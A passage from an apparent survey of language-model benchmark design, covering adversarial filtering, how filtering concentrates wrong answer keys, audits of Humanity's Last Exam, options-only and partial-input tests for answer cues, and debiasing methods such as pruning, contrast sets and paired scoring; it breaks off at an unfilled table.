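A and B are equally good, but B scores 50 points higher on the filtered items. C is better than both but ranks below B because it shares more of A's errors than B does. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's pretraining data, so that the new model makes different mistakes. They add that any imperfect model would score zero on a benchmark made only of its own errors.

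Phang and colleagues found that filtering with strong adversaries lowered the scores of nearly all the networks, not only the adversaries themselves. This is a good reply to the charge that filtering collects one model's quirks, although disputed labels probably account for some of the shared difficulty. The objection about coverage remains, because a set of items can be hard for every model and still leave out most of the task.

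Easy items can also be more informative than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt. But when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related variants, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A filter that deleted every prompt a strong model got right on one attempt would have removed most of the items that revealed this drop.

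Another argument for hard items is that they make small test sets more useful. Bowman and Dahl note that a few thousand items are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% requires about a hundred times as many. This supports writing new hard items, but deleting easy ones from an existing test set does not have the same effect.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 items. Both get 930 right and both get 20 wrong. Only the first model gets another 20 right, and only the second gets the remaining 30 right, so they score 95% and 96%. If the designer deletes 900 of the items that both got right, the scores become 50% and 60%. The gap has grown from one point to ten, but the evidence is still the same 50 items, with 30 favouring the second model and 20 favouring the first. If the models were equally good, the second would still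 win at least 30 of those 50 items about one time in ten. A real filter would do worse, because it would also delete some of the 50 items on which the models differ.

### How key errors accumulate

A key error is an item whose official answer is wrong. An adversary that can do the task will usually disagree with that answer, so the filter will count the item as one the adversary failed.

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 items, 5% are labeled with the wrong answer. The adversary correctly answers 95% of the correctly labeled items and disagrees with the label on 95% of the mislabeled ones. The designer deletes every item where the adversary's answer matches the label.

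| | Sound items | Wrong keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Deleted | 9,025 | 25 | 9,050 |
| Kept | 475 | 475 | 950 |

Half of the surviving items have a wrong key, compared with one in twenty before filtering. Less than 0.3% of the deleted items had a wrong key. A perfect model would score only 50% on the filtered benchmark, because half of its correct answers would not match the key.

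In general, let *e* be the share of wrong keys at the start, *a* the adversary's accuracy on sound items and *c* the share of wrong keys that it contradicts. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is then

*e c* / [*e c* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)].

With *e* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.95, as in the example, the result depends heavily on how good the adversary is.

| Adversary's accuracy on sound items | Wrong keys among the survivors |
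|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 83% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, and it also gets worse with repetition. Suppose the designer filters the 950 survivors again with a stronger model that solves 80% of the remaining sound items and contradicts 95% of the remaining wrong keys. That leaves 95 sound items and about 451 wrong keys, so 83% of the benchmark is now wrong. (Shirali and colleagues' theorem describes a similar build-up of randomly labelled items in benchmarks that grow.)

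This calculation fits benchmarks that delete every question a strong model answers correctly. It fits AFLite less well, because AFLite keeps many items that its classifiers often get right. *KMMMU*, the Korean exam benchmark, does delete such questions, and it kept only about 5% of its original questions after filtering and removing duplicates. If 1% of the original answer keys had been wrong and nearly all of those questions had survived, they would make up about a fifth of the benchmark. If only 0.1% had been wrong, they would make up about 2%. Official exam keys may well be that reliable, but when a filter removes this many questions, even a low initial error rate matters.

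### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known recent benchmark whose questions were selected because models failed them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) as a test of expert academic knowledge. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, published the final account in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). HLE has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers, professors and people with graduate degrees. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

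Contributors had to test each question on leading models before they could submit it. They tested questions with images on four models, including GPT-4o and o1, and text-only questions on those four and two more. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model chose the right option, since that might be luck. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers. They offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

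A screen that keeps the questions models get wrong is more likely to keep those with an incorrect answer key, because a model that solves such a question appears to fail. The review did not fully make up for this. Reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, but many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution completely. After release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors.

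The number of wrong answers is disputed. In 2025, researchers at FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The organisers had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, and put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. For biology, chemistry and health they found about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer made a question count as disputed. They argue that a single reviewer can miss a decisive fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper, and that some answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience. Those are fair points, and disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong. But if other experts can't confirm an answer, a model's failure to give it is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of the subject.

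In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside specialists and language models, followed by a final review by their own experts. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. These figures don't show how many answers were wrong. Some revisions changed only an answer's explanation or fixed faulty notation, and many questions are uncertain because the team could not reliably settle answers in those fields.

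One revised question concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept the first model's words if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. For the algorithm as defined, the correct answer is always, so a screening model that gave that answer would have been marked wrong.

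Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions. Their main results cover seven of those models, including the five below. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Original, all | Corrected, all | Original, changed questions | Corrected, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
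| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about a quarter of the text-only set.

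The corrected questions were also relatively easy. Grok 4.1 scored 43.1% on them but 29.0% on the corrected benchmark as a whole, and every other model also did at least slightly better on them. This would be expected if wrong answer keys had caused the screen to keep questions that models could solve. However, the researchers used language models to help find errors and propose corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new answers may still be biased towards what models tend to answer.

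Correcting the errors in HLE raised scores by 8 to 12 points without changing the order of the models, apart from breaking one tie. Errors may affect the ranking more as models approach the highest score the answer key allows. If 15% of the key's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and differences near that level would mostly reflect which models gave the same wrong answers as the key.

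Selecting questions that the models of 2024 failed made HLE difficult only for a while. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, which Phan and colleagues described as partly by design, since both models had been used to screen the questions. DeepSeek R1, which had not, scored only 8.5% on the text-only part, so the questions were also hard for other models of that time. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached the 40.4% in the table. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. Gemini 3 Pro's score is below that, but it is still five times o1's score from about a year earlier. Any wrong answer keys that the selection let in remain until someone corrects them. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to when models reach the limit that errors impose.

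### When another round does more harm than good

The calculation above is a reason to check the answers after each round, before starting the next. In the example, experts who checked the 950 survivors would see 475 of the 500 wrong keys after reading less than a tenth of the dataset. Correcting those keys, or removing the questions, would leave a small, hard and sound benchmark. Filtering is then a good way to find key errors. It damages the benchmark when the designer skips the check, or when the questions are too specialised for anyone to check.

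Several experts could check whether the problem is serious by answering just a sample, perhaps 100 surviving items and 100 deleted ones, without seeing the official answers. If they dispute 20 of the survivors, the share they would dispute among all survivors is probably between 12% and 28%. A much lower rate among the deleted items would show that the filter is concentrating errors or ambiguous items. Confident model answers that contradict the official ones can help reviewers decide which items to check first. On the changed HLE questions, GPT-5.2 had often been confident in answers that the old key marked wrong. Its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

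Designers can use partial-input tests to measure the benefit of a filtering round. If models' accuracy without the premise or question falls sharply while people still do well on complete items, the filter is removing cues. By this measure, replacing BERT with RoBERTa as the SNLI adversary achieved little, because it made the dataset much harder but hardly lowered hypothesis-only accuracy.

The designer should also repeat the filtering with two or three unrelated adversaries and compare the resulting model rankings. Rankings inevitably vary somewhat on a small test set, so random subsets of the same size are the right baseline. If the rankings vary much more between adversaries than between random subsets, the benchmark partly measures how closely each model resembles the adversary. Sorting a sample of items by the skill they require, before and after filtering, would show whether a skill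 has disappeared.

Another round of filtering does more harm than good once the share of disputed answers is rising and partial-input accuracy has stopped falling. The same is true once every model scores close to chance, as on the most heavily filtered MultiNLI, because good and bad models then get nearly the same score.

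## Do models that were never trained on the benchmark use its cues?

Most researchers now test a language model by prompting it with each question, perhaps with a few solved examples, without training it on the benchmark's own data. There was some reason to expect this to end the problem of cues. The workers who wrote SNLI often used "sleeping" in contradictions, but a model that has never seen SNLI's training split has no obvious way to learn that pattern. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended this kind of testing, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that one would expect a model that wasn't trained on a task to behave differently from one that was.

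Whether that hope came true depends on which of three claims is meant: that a benchmark contains a cue, that a model can exploit it, or that the model's reported score depends on it. Suppose the longest option in a school exam is usually right. The exam contains this cue whether or not anyone notices it. A student who does well when given only the options can exploit it. But the same student may read the questions when given them, and would then get nearly the same mark on an exam without the cue.

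Three claims about a cue each need a different experiment. Training a classifier on part of the input can prove that the cue exists. Prompting a model with the same part tests whether it can exploit the cue without that training. To find out whether a score depends on the cue, researchers have to change the cue and leave the question in place.

### How cues reach a model without benchmark training

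Pretraining is the broadest way a model can learn to use a benchmark's cues without training on the benchmark. A model trained on much of the web has learned how people write and which statements are likely to be true, so it can often spot a garbled ending in HellaSwag, or a false statement in a science test, without seeing the question.

A model may also have learned the word patterns of a particular dataset. Proebsting and Poliak trained a hypothesis-only BERT classifier on human-written SNLI items. It labeled 72% of SNLI items correctly, and 88% of items that GPT-4 had written from the same instructions. GPT-4 therefore associates words with labels much as the SNLI workers did, and more consistently. It could have learned this from public copies of SNLI, or the instructions could have led both people and the model to the same easy solutions. The experiment tested what GPT-4 writes, which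 may differ from how it answers such items.

Developers can also tune a model on text that resembles the benchmark, as Google did when it raised Gemini's HellaSwag scores with extracts from the websites HellaSwag draws on. Putting solved examples in the prompt is a weaker form of this tuning. A capable model can also use the options of a multiple-choice question to guess what the question was.

### Classifiers trained on the options alone

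In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used each benchmark's training split where it had one, and otherwise trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half. The last column below estimates the share of questions that can be answered from the options alone, using the same correction for lucky guesses as before.

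| Benchmark | Options only | Chance | Estimated share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 19% |

MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with ten options instead of four, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. The estimated share of questions answerable from the options alone is nearly twice as high as in MMLU. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions that experts wrote with help from language models. MMMU-Pro asks about images, so the classifier saw neither the question nor the picture. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make it easier to answer without the question. The benchmarks differ in other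 ways, but the pattern fits what happened with SWAG and HellaSwag.

Qwen3-4B brings knowledge from pretraining, so not all of these points come from regularities peculiar to the benchmark. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, separated the two with an older and less knowledgeable model, T5-Large, which they also trained on options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but hardly beat the most common answer letter on ARC, the set of school science questions. HellaSwag therefore contains a cue that a model can learn from the dataset, while success on ARC seems to require knowledge from elsewhere. (ARC also has far fewer training questions, so T5 could have missed a weak cue.)

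Models can exploit a benchmark's cues much more after training. When Chandak and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3-4B the MMLU-Pro options in a prompt, it scored 23%, which is 13 points above chance, compared with 31 points above chance after training. This partly supports the hope that prompting would reduce the problem, at least for a small model.

### When the partial-input test finds nothing

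The two tests in that table give opposite results for GoldenSwag, which Chizhov and colleagues built from the HellaSwag questions least affected by the flaws they had found. Models prompted with only the answer options scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher. A designer who had run only the prompted test would have concluded that the selection had worked.

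A trained classifier can also miss a cue if it sees the wrong part of the input. Feng and colleagues showed this with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two words together determined the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
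| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word predicts the label by itself. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis or only the premise therefore gains nothing from the code. But a classifier that sees both sentences can look up the answer and get every item right without understanding either one.

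Real benchmarks don't contain planted code words, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise, so the extra word eliminated about 15% of its errors. The classifier learned to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the premise ends in "camera", because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact, since a person would not say that the word "camera" contradicts crying. One could argue that it reflects a fact about the world, but a hypothesis-only test cannot detect the pattern in either case.

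A low partial-input score therefore rules out only the cues that the tested model could find in the part it saw.

### What models can do with the options alone

Balepur and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that prompting alone could produce high options-only scores. They gave four open models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag questions, after 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer letter. The largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

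They then tested whether the models had memorised the answers. One prompt gave the question with the correct answer in all four positions, and another left the options blank. Only a model that remembered the official letter could do well on these prompts, and the scores hardly ever beat the baseline. The test would not detect a model that had memorised the questions with the options in a different order.

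The study also found that the models did worse on ARC and MMLU when asked about one option at a time than when they saw all four together, so part of their success came from comparing the options. A filter or audit that scores each option separately would miss cues that appear only in that comparison.

Newer models do better on some benchmarks when they see only the answer options, and letting them reason first helps a little. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly from the options alone. Reasoning improved the options-only score in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and it improved the score with the question present in at least 25.

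The SuperGPQA results are the most worrying. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well from the options alone as they did with the question included, so nearly all of their reported scores could have come from the options. Reasoning noticeably widened the gap between the two scores, which suggests that the models then used the question.

### A judges' exam filtered against one model

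In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested newer models and combined the options-only test with filtering. The benchmark has 11,990 official four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal court judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, eight times per question in random orders, and deleted every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the filter had worked by that measure.

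Other models then took the same options-only test. Raw scores can mislead here, because many models favour a particular answer letter, and the right answer was A in 29% of the remaining questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model's habit would earn by itself,

habit = Σ (share of the model's answers at position *j*) × (share of right answers at position *j*),

and subtracted it from the score.

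| Model, options only | Score | Expected from habit | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B shows why the correction matters, since it beat chance by four points simply by answering A 92% of the time. Of the 18 models that had no part in the filtering, the four at the top of the table scored well above the score their answer habits alone would give, and the other 14 were within about three points of that score. Filtering against a weaker model had left a great deal for the strongest models to exploit. The same happened with SWAG and BERT, but here the models had not been trained on the benchmark.

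The questions have been public since 2024, so the models might have remembered them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models for its exact wording, which they could not work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it nearly word for word in 8.6% of the cases tested, so it had probably seen some of the questions. But when given only the options, it did no better on those questions than on the other questions.

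Simple features don't explain the scores either. Picking the longest option scores 27.8% on the full set, and searching for each option's wording in Ukrainian legislation scores below chance. Ovcharov concludes that the models recognise plausible law. For example, one question is about which transactions a child under 14 may carry out. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can tell which phrase is the real legal term without reading the question.

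This makes it hard to say whether the models are using a cue at all. Knowing the law and deciding which rule answers the question are both large parts of what the exam tests. On LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% from the options alone. Those options contain no law to recognise, because they only refer to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"). GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on a sample of the filtered Ukrainian questions when it could see them in full, so seeing the question helped it a lot. Ovcharov did not test people on the options alone, and a good lawyer might well beat chance too.

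### Guessing the missing question

A model can also succeed by guessing the missing question from the answer options. If the options are a glass bottle, a newspaper, a banana peel and a plastic bag, the question is probably about decay, perhaps which item decays fastest. Someone who guesses this and picks the banana peel has used some knowledge of science.

In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering directly on ARC and MMLU. The researchers also examined 43 sampled ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the official answer. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. None was word for word the same, which makes exact memorisation unlikely. In the sample of cases where LLaMA-2 picked a wrong answer, its question never meant the same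 as the original.

The 2025 follow-up examined the written reasoning of three models with high options-only scores. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

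These percentages suggest, but don't prove, that guessing the question produced the right answer. A model that picked the right option for a bad reason could then write a question to suit it, and that question would often resemble the original. Written reasoning may also differ from the process that determined the answer. In one of several checks, Balepur and colleagues added obvious oddities to the options, and the models always mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. The researchers still treat the reasoning only as soft evidence.

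In a more direct example, the researchers hid a question about what could demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat and showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini picked the car engine, the right answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. The switch shows that it had relied on a shallow cue.

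*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an audit. It flags a shortcut only if at least two of three strong models find the answer from the options alone and their guess at the question doesn't match the original. On a sample of questions, GPT-5 agreed with people 82% of the time about whether the two matched. The audit's rule is sensible for a test of knowledge, because a model that reconstructs a science question still has to answer it. It is less convincing for a benchmark about understanding a passage or a premise, because a model that can guess the question from its options may not need to read the text.

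### Whether the reported score depends on the cue

Research on natural language inference provides better evidence about whether models use these cues, because researchers can change the premise without changing the hypothesis. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For example, moving the premise from a green field to the Sahara changes the label for the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from contradiction to entailment.

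A RoBERTa model trained on the original SNLI, cues included, was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items and 75% of another 300 from a related task, without any training on edited items. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa did worse on items changed from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% right. It used the premise despite being trained on a dataset full of cues, though the cues still seem to have misled it in some cases.

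Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test. They point out that deleting the premise is a poor way to test a model trained on complete pairs, because the strange input may itself make the model behave oddly. That objection also applies to Tsuchiya's experiment with blanked-out premises. Elazar and colleagues instead swapped in the premise from a randomly chosen item. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the correct label is neutral. Their measure, attentiveness, is the share of the model's entailment and contradiction answers that change after the swap.

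Attentiveness varied greatly between datasets. It ranged from 47% to 82% for models trained on MultiNLI. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, models changed more than 97% of their answers, even though models trained on only part of the input did well too. So a strong cue in the data doesn't reliably show whether models ignore the rest of the input.

GPT-3 was not trained on MultiNLI for this experiment, and its results depended on the prompt. With no solved examples, its attentiveness on MultiNLI was 92.9%. With three examples of each label, its accuracy on the normal test rose but its attentiveness fell to 62.0%, which means it kept 38% of its entailment and contradiction answers when the premise had become irrelevant. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI, but that would not explain why its attentiveness was so high without examples. It seems more likely that GPT-3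 learned or recalled from the examples how MultiNLI items usually look.

However, the habit of ignoring an irrelevant premise did not raise the reported score of at least one model, T5-large. When Elazar and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI plus randomly paired sentences labelled neutral, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but its accuracy on the standard MultiNLI test stayed at 89.3%.

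The most recent evidence on NLI comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who removed all the nouns from test items and measured how much of its lead over chance each model kept:

share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance).

All models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, the adversarially written benchmark. Memorisation can't easily explain the difference. In the public training data of one model, ANLI's source texts were much more common than MultiNLI's, and items whose premises appeared in that data were no easier to solve without nouns than other items.

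To rule out memory altogether, the researchers used 316 new items about recent events, some written in the style of MultiNLI and some written to avoid its best-known cues. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their lead on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. When they instead removed the function words, including negations such as "not", the advantage reversed. The models can therefore use MultiNLI's cues in sentences they have never seen. But removing words damages the sentences, so the test does not show how much an ordinary MultiNLI score depends on those cues.

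*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test that gives a rough measure of how much a score on a multiple-choice benchmark depends on the options. The test pools the options of several questions, so a model has to find each answer in a longer shared list. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. On MMLU-Pro it fell by only 1.2 points, while the smaller Gemma 4 26B fell from 72.5% to 51.8%. Pooling disrupts patterns within a set of options, but it also makes guessing harder and adds wrong answers to consider, so the drops can't be attributed entirely to cues.

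*Auditing Failure Attribution* describes a more precise test for models that look for the error in a record of actions. The researchers move one cue within the record and leave the error where it is, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. They also measure accuracy, because a model can depend on a cue without always following it. Few studies of multiple-choice benchmarks have run a comparable test with the question included, so high options-only scores are much better documented than models' actual reliance on the options.

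A score can also depend on shortcuts that don't rely on patterns across a benchmark. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how frontier models answered science questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct came from methods such as guessing, trying out numbers, or choosing an answer first and then checking it. Discouraging these methods lowered the reported accuracy considerably. Filtering a benchmark for statistical cues would not prevent such methods, because a model can try out numbers on a single question without learning anything from the others.

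## What can a benchmark designer do when cues remain?

A designer who accepts that some cues will survive filtering still needs to measure how strong they are. For a benchmark about pictures, the usual check is a blind test, in which a model answers without the picture. A model may score well on this test because it learned relevant facts in pretraining, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or because the benchmark's answers follow a pattern, such as "2" being the answer to most counting questions in VSI-Bench. Designers can break up a pattern by choosing different questions, but they cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining.

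### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues separate the two causes with a stress test. They split the test questions at random into five parts and trained a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and official answers of four parts. The model then answered the fifth, still without pictures. They repeated this until the model had answered every part, and compared the result with its score before training. The gain is what the model learned from the benchmark's other questions. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics card for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

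| Benchmark, text only | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical questions | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The multiple-choice scores are the average probability the model gave to the right option, and the numerical scores include partial credit for close answers.

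The model learned a lot from VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use question templates, but almost nothing from MMMU, whose questions require specialist knowledge. GPT-4o still answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably mostly because of pretrained knowledge. An ordinary blind test also would not have shown the difference between MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. The untrained model scored about 25% on both, but training helped it much more on VSI-Bench.

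These benchmarks use images and video, but the cues are in the text, so the same test would work on a reading benchmark with the passages withheld. A small gain is only weak evidence that a benchmark is clean, because a stronger model might learn more. The result also depends on the scoring rule. On MMMU, averaging probabilities gives the loss of 0.7 points, while counting correct answers gives a gain of 5.4.

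Designers can also use the test to work out how to repair a benchmark. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees, on hand-made features of the VSI-Bench questions. Its estimates of an object's size depended almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate the size of one accurately without the video. Ceiling lights make much better questions because their sizes vary far more, with an average of 71.8 cm and a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

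### Pruning, with a control

Designers who prefer to delete questions can use iterative bias pruning, which Brown and colleagues adapted from AFLite. It runs the same loop on scores from the stress test, and stops when it reaches a fixed limit on removals or when no remaining question scores above a threshold.

Deleting questions can change a model's score for reasons unrelated to cues, so the researchers compared each pruned set with random deletions of the same size. They treated a fall in a model's blind score, meaning its score without the video, as the main sign of success, and the gap between its scores with and without the video as a secondary one. They used LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had trained on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. This training had raised its score with video by 20.4 points, to 57.1, and its blind score by 18.8 points, to 44.7, so nearly all of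 the improvement was possible without the video.

Filters that the researchers wrote by hand for each question type produced the best pruned set. One filter deleted objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. The filters removed 54% of the questions and left 2,362, which Brown and colleagues released as VSI-Bench-Debiased. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random deletion left the gap at 12.4. Automated pruning within each question type removed as many questions but widened the gap only to between 14.1 and 14.7.

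This is progress, but cues remain. On the debiased set, the trained model's blind score is still 11.7 points above the untrained model's. The gap between normal and blind scores widened substantially for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest initial blind scores. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. There is also no single correct set of questions to delete. When the language model and the random forest each chose 200, they agreed on only about 19. The researchers did not repeat the stress test on the debiased set, so nobody knows whether the deletions created new patterns.

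*Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models each scored only 6.3 points lower on VSI-Bench-Debiased than on the original benchmark, where they scored 62.7 and 63.3, and treats this as evidence of real spatial understanding. But the untrained LLaVA-Video-7B, which had little chance to learn the cues, lost 5.4 points, so a loss of about that size may only reflect the different mix of questions. The models' blind scores on the debiased set would be better evidence.

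Deleting questions also doesn't correct wrong reference answers in those that remain. *ReVSI* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench and criticises the original's noisy 3D annotations. On the rebuilt version, models trained for this kind of test no longer showed the large, consistent advantage they had shown on the original.

*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes a blunter filter, which deletes every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. Every model then scores zero without the images on the remaining questions, but only because the filter selected for that. The filter also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If five models guess independently on questions with four options, at least one of them will be right on about 76% of the questions, so the filter would delete about three quarters of a benchmark that had no cues.

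### Adding a near-copy with a different answer

A designer can also keep an item that contains a cue and add a nearly identical item for which the cue is misleading. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew each dataset well made small edits to some of its test items, usually changing the right answer. The edited versions of an item are called its contrast set. The researchers made the edits without checking them against a model, so that the contrast sets would not just reflect one model's mistakes.

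The strictest score credits a model only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right. These are the results of strong models of the time on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Original and edits all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
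| NLVR2, statements about two photos | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The first two DROP scores include partial credit. The researchers also tested themselves on four datasets, using items that someone else had edited. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. Their largest drop on any dataset was 6.8 points, so the edits had not made the items much harder for people. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items.

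A contrast set pairs original test examples with edited versions. When an edit changes the correct answer, a rule that uses only the unedited words must get at least one version wrong, because it gives the same answer to both. Cues in the edited words can still survive. Gardner and colleagues also concede that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but not confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every relevant variation.

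### Scoring pairs

The Winograd twins already have this structure, but the standard score treats each twin as a separate question. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave credit only when a model got both twins right. Guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%. A model that ignores the word differing between the twins picks the same noun both times, so it scores 50% on single questions and zero on pairs.

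They tested a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande, and repeated the test with the two candidate nouns deleted from the sentence.

| | Single questions | Pairs |
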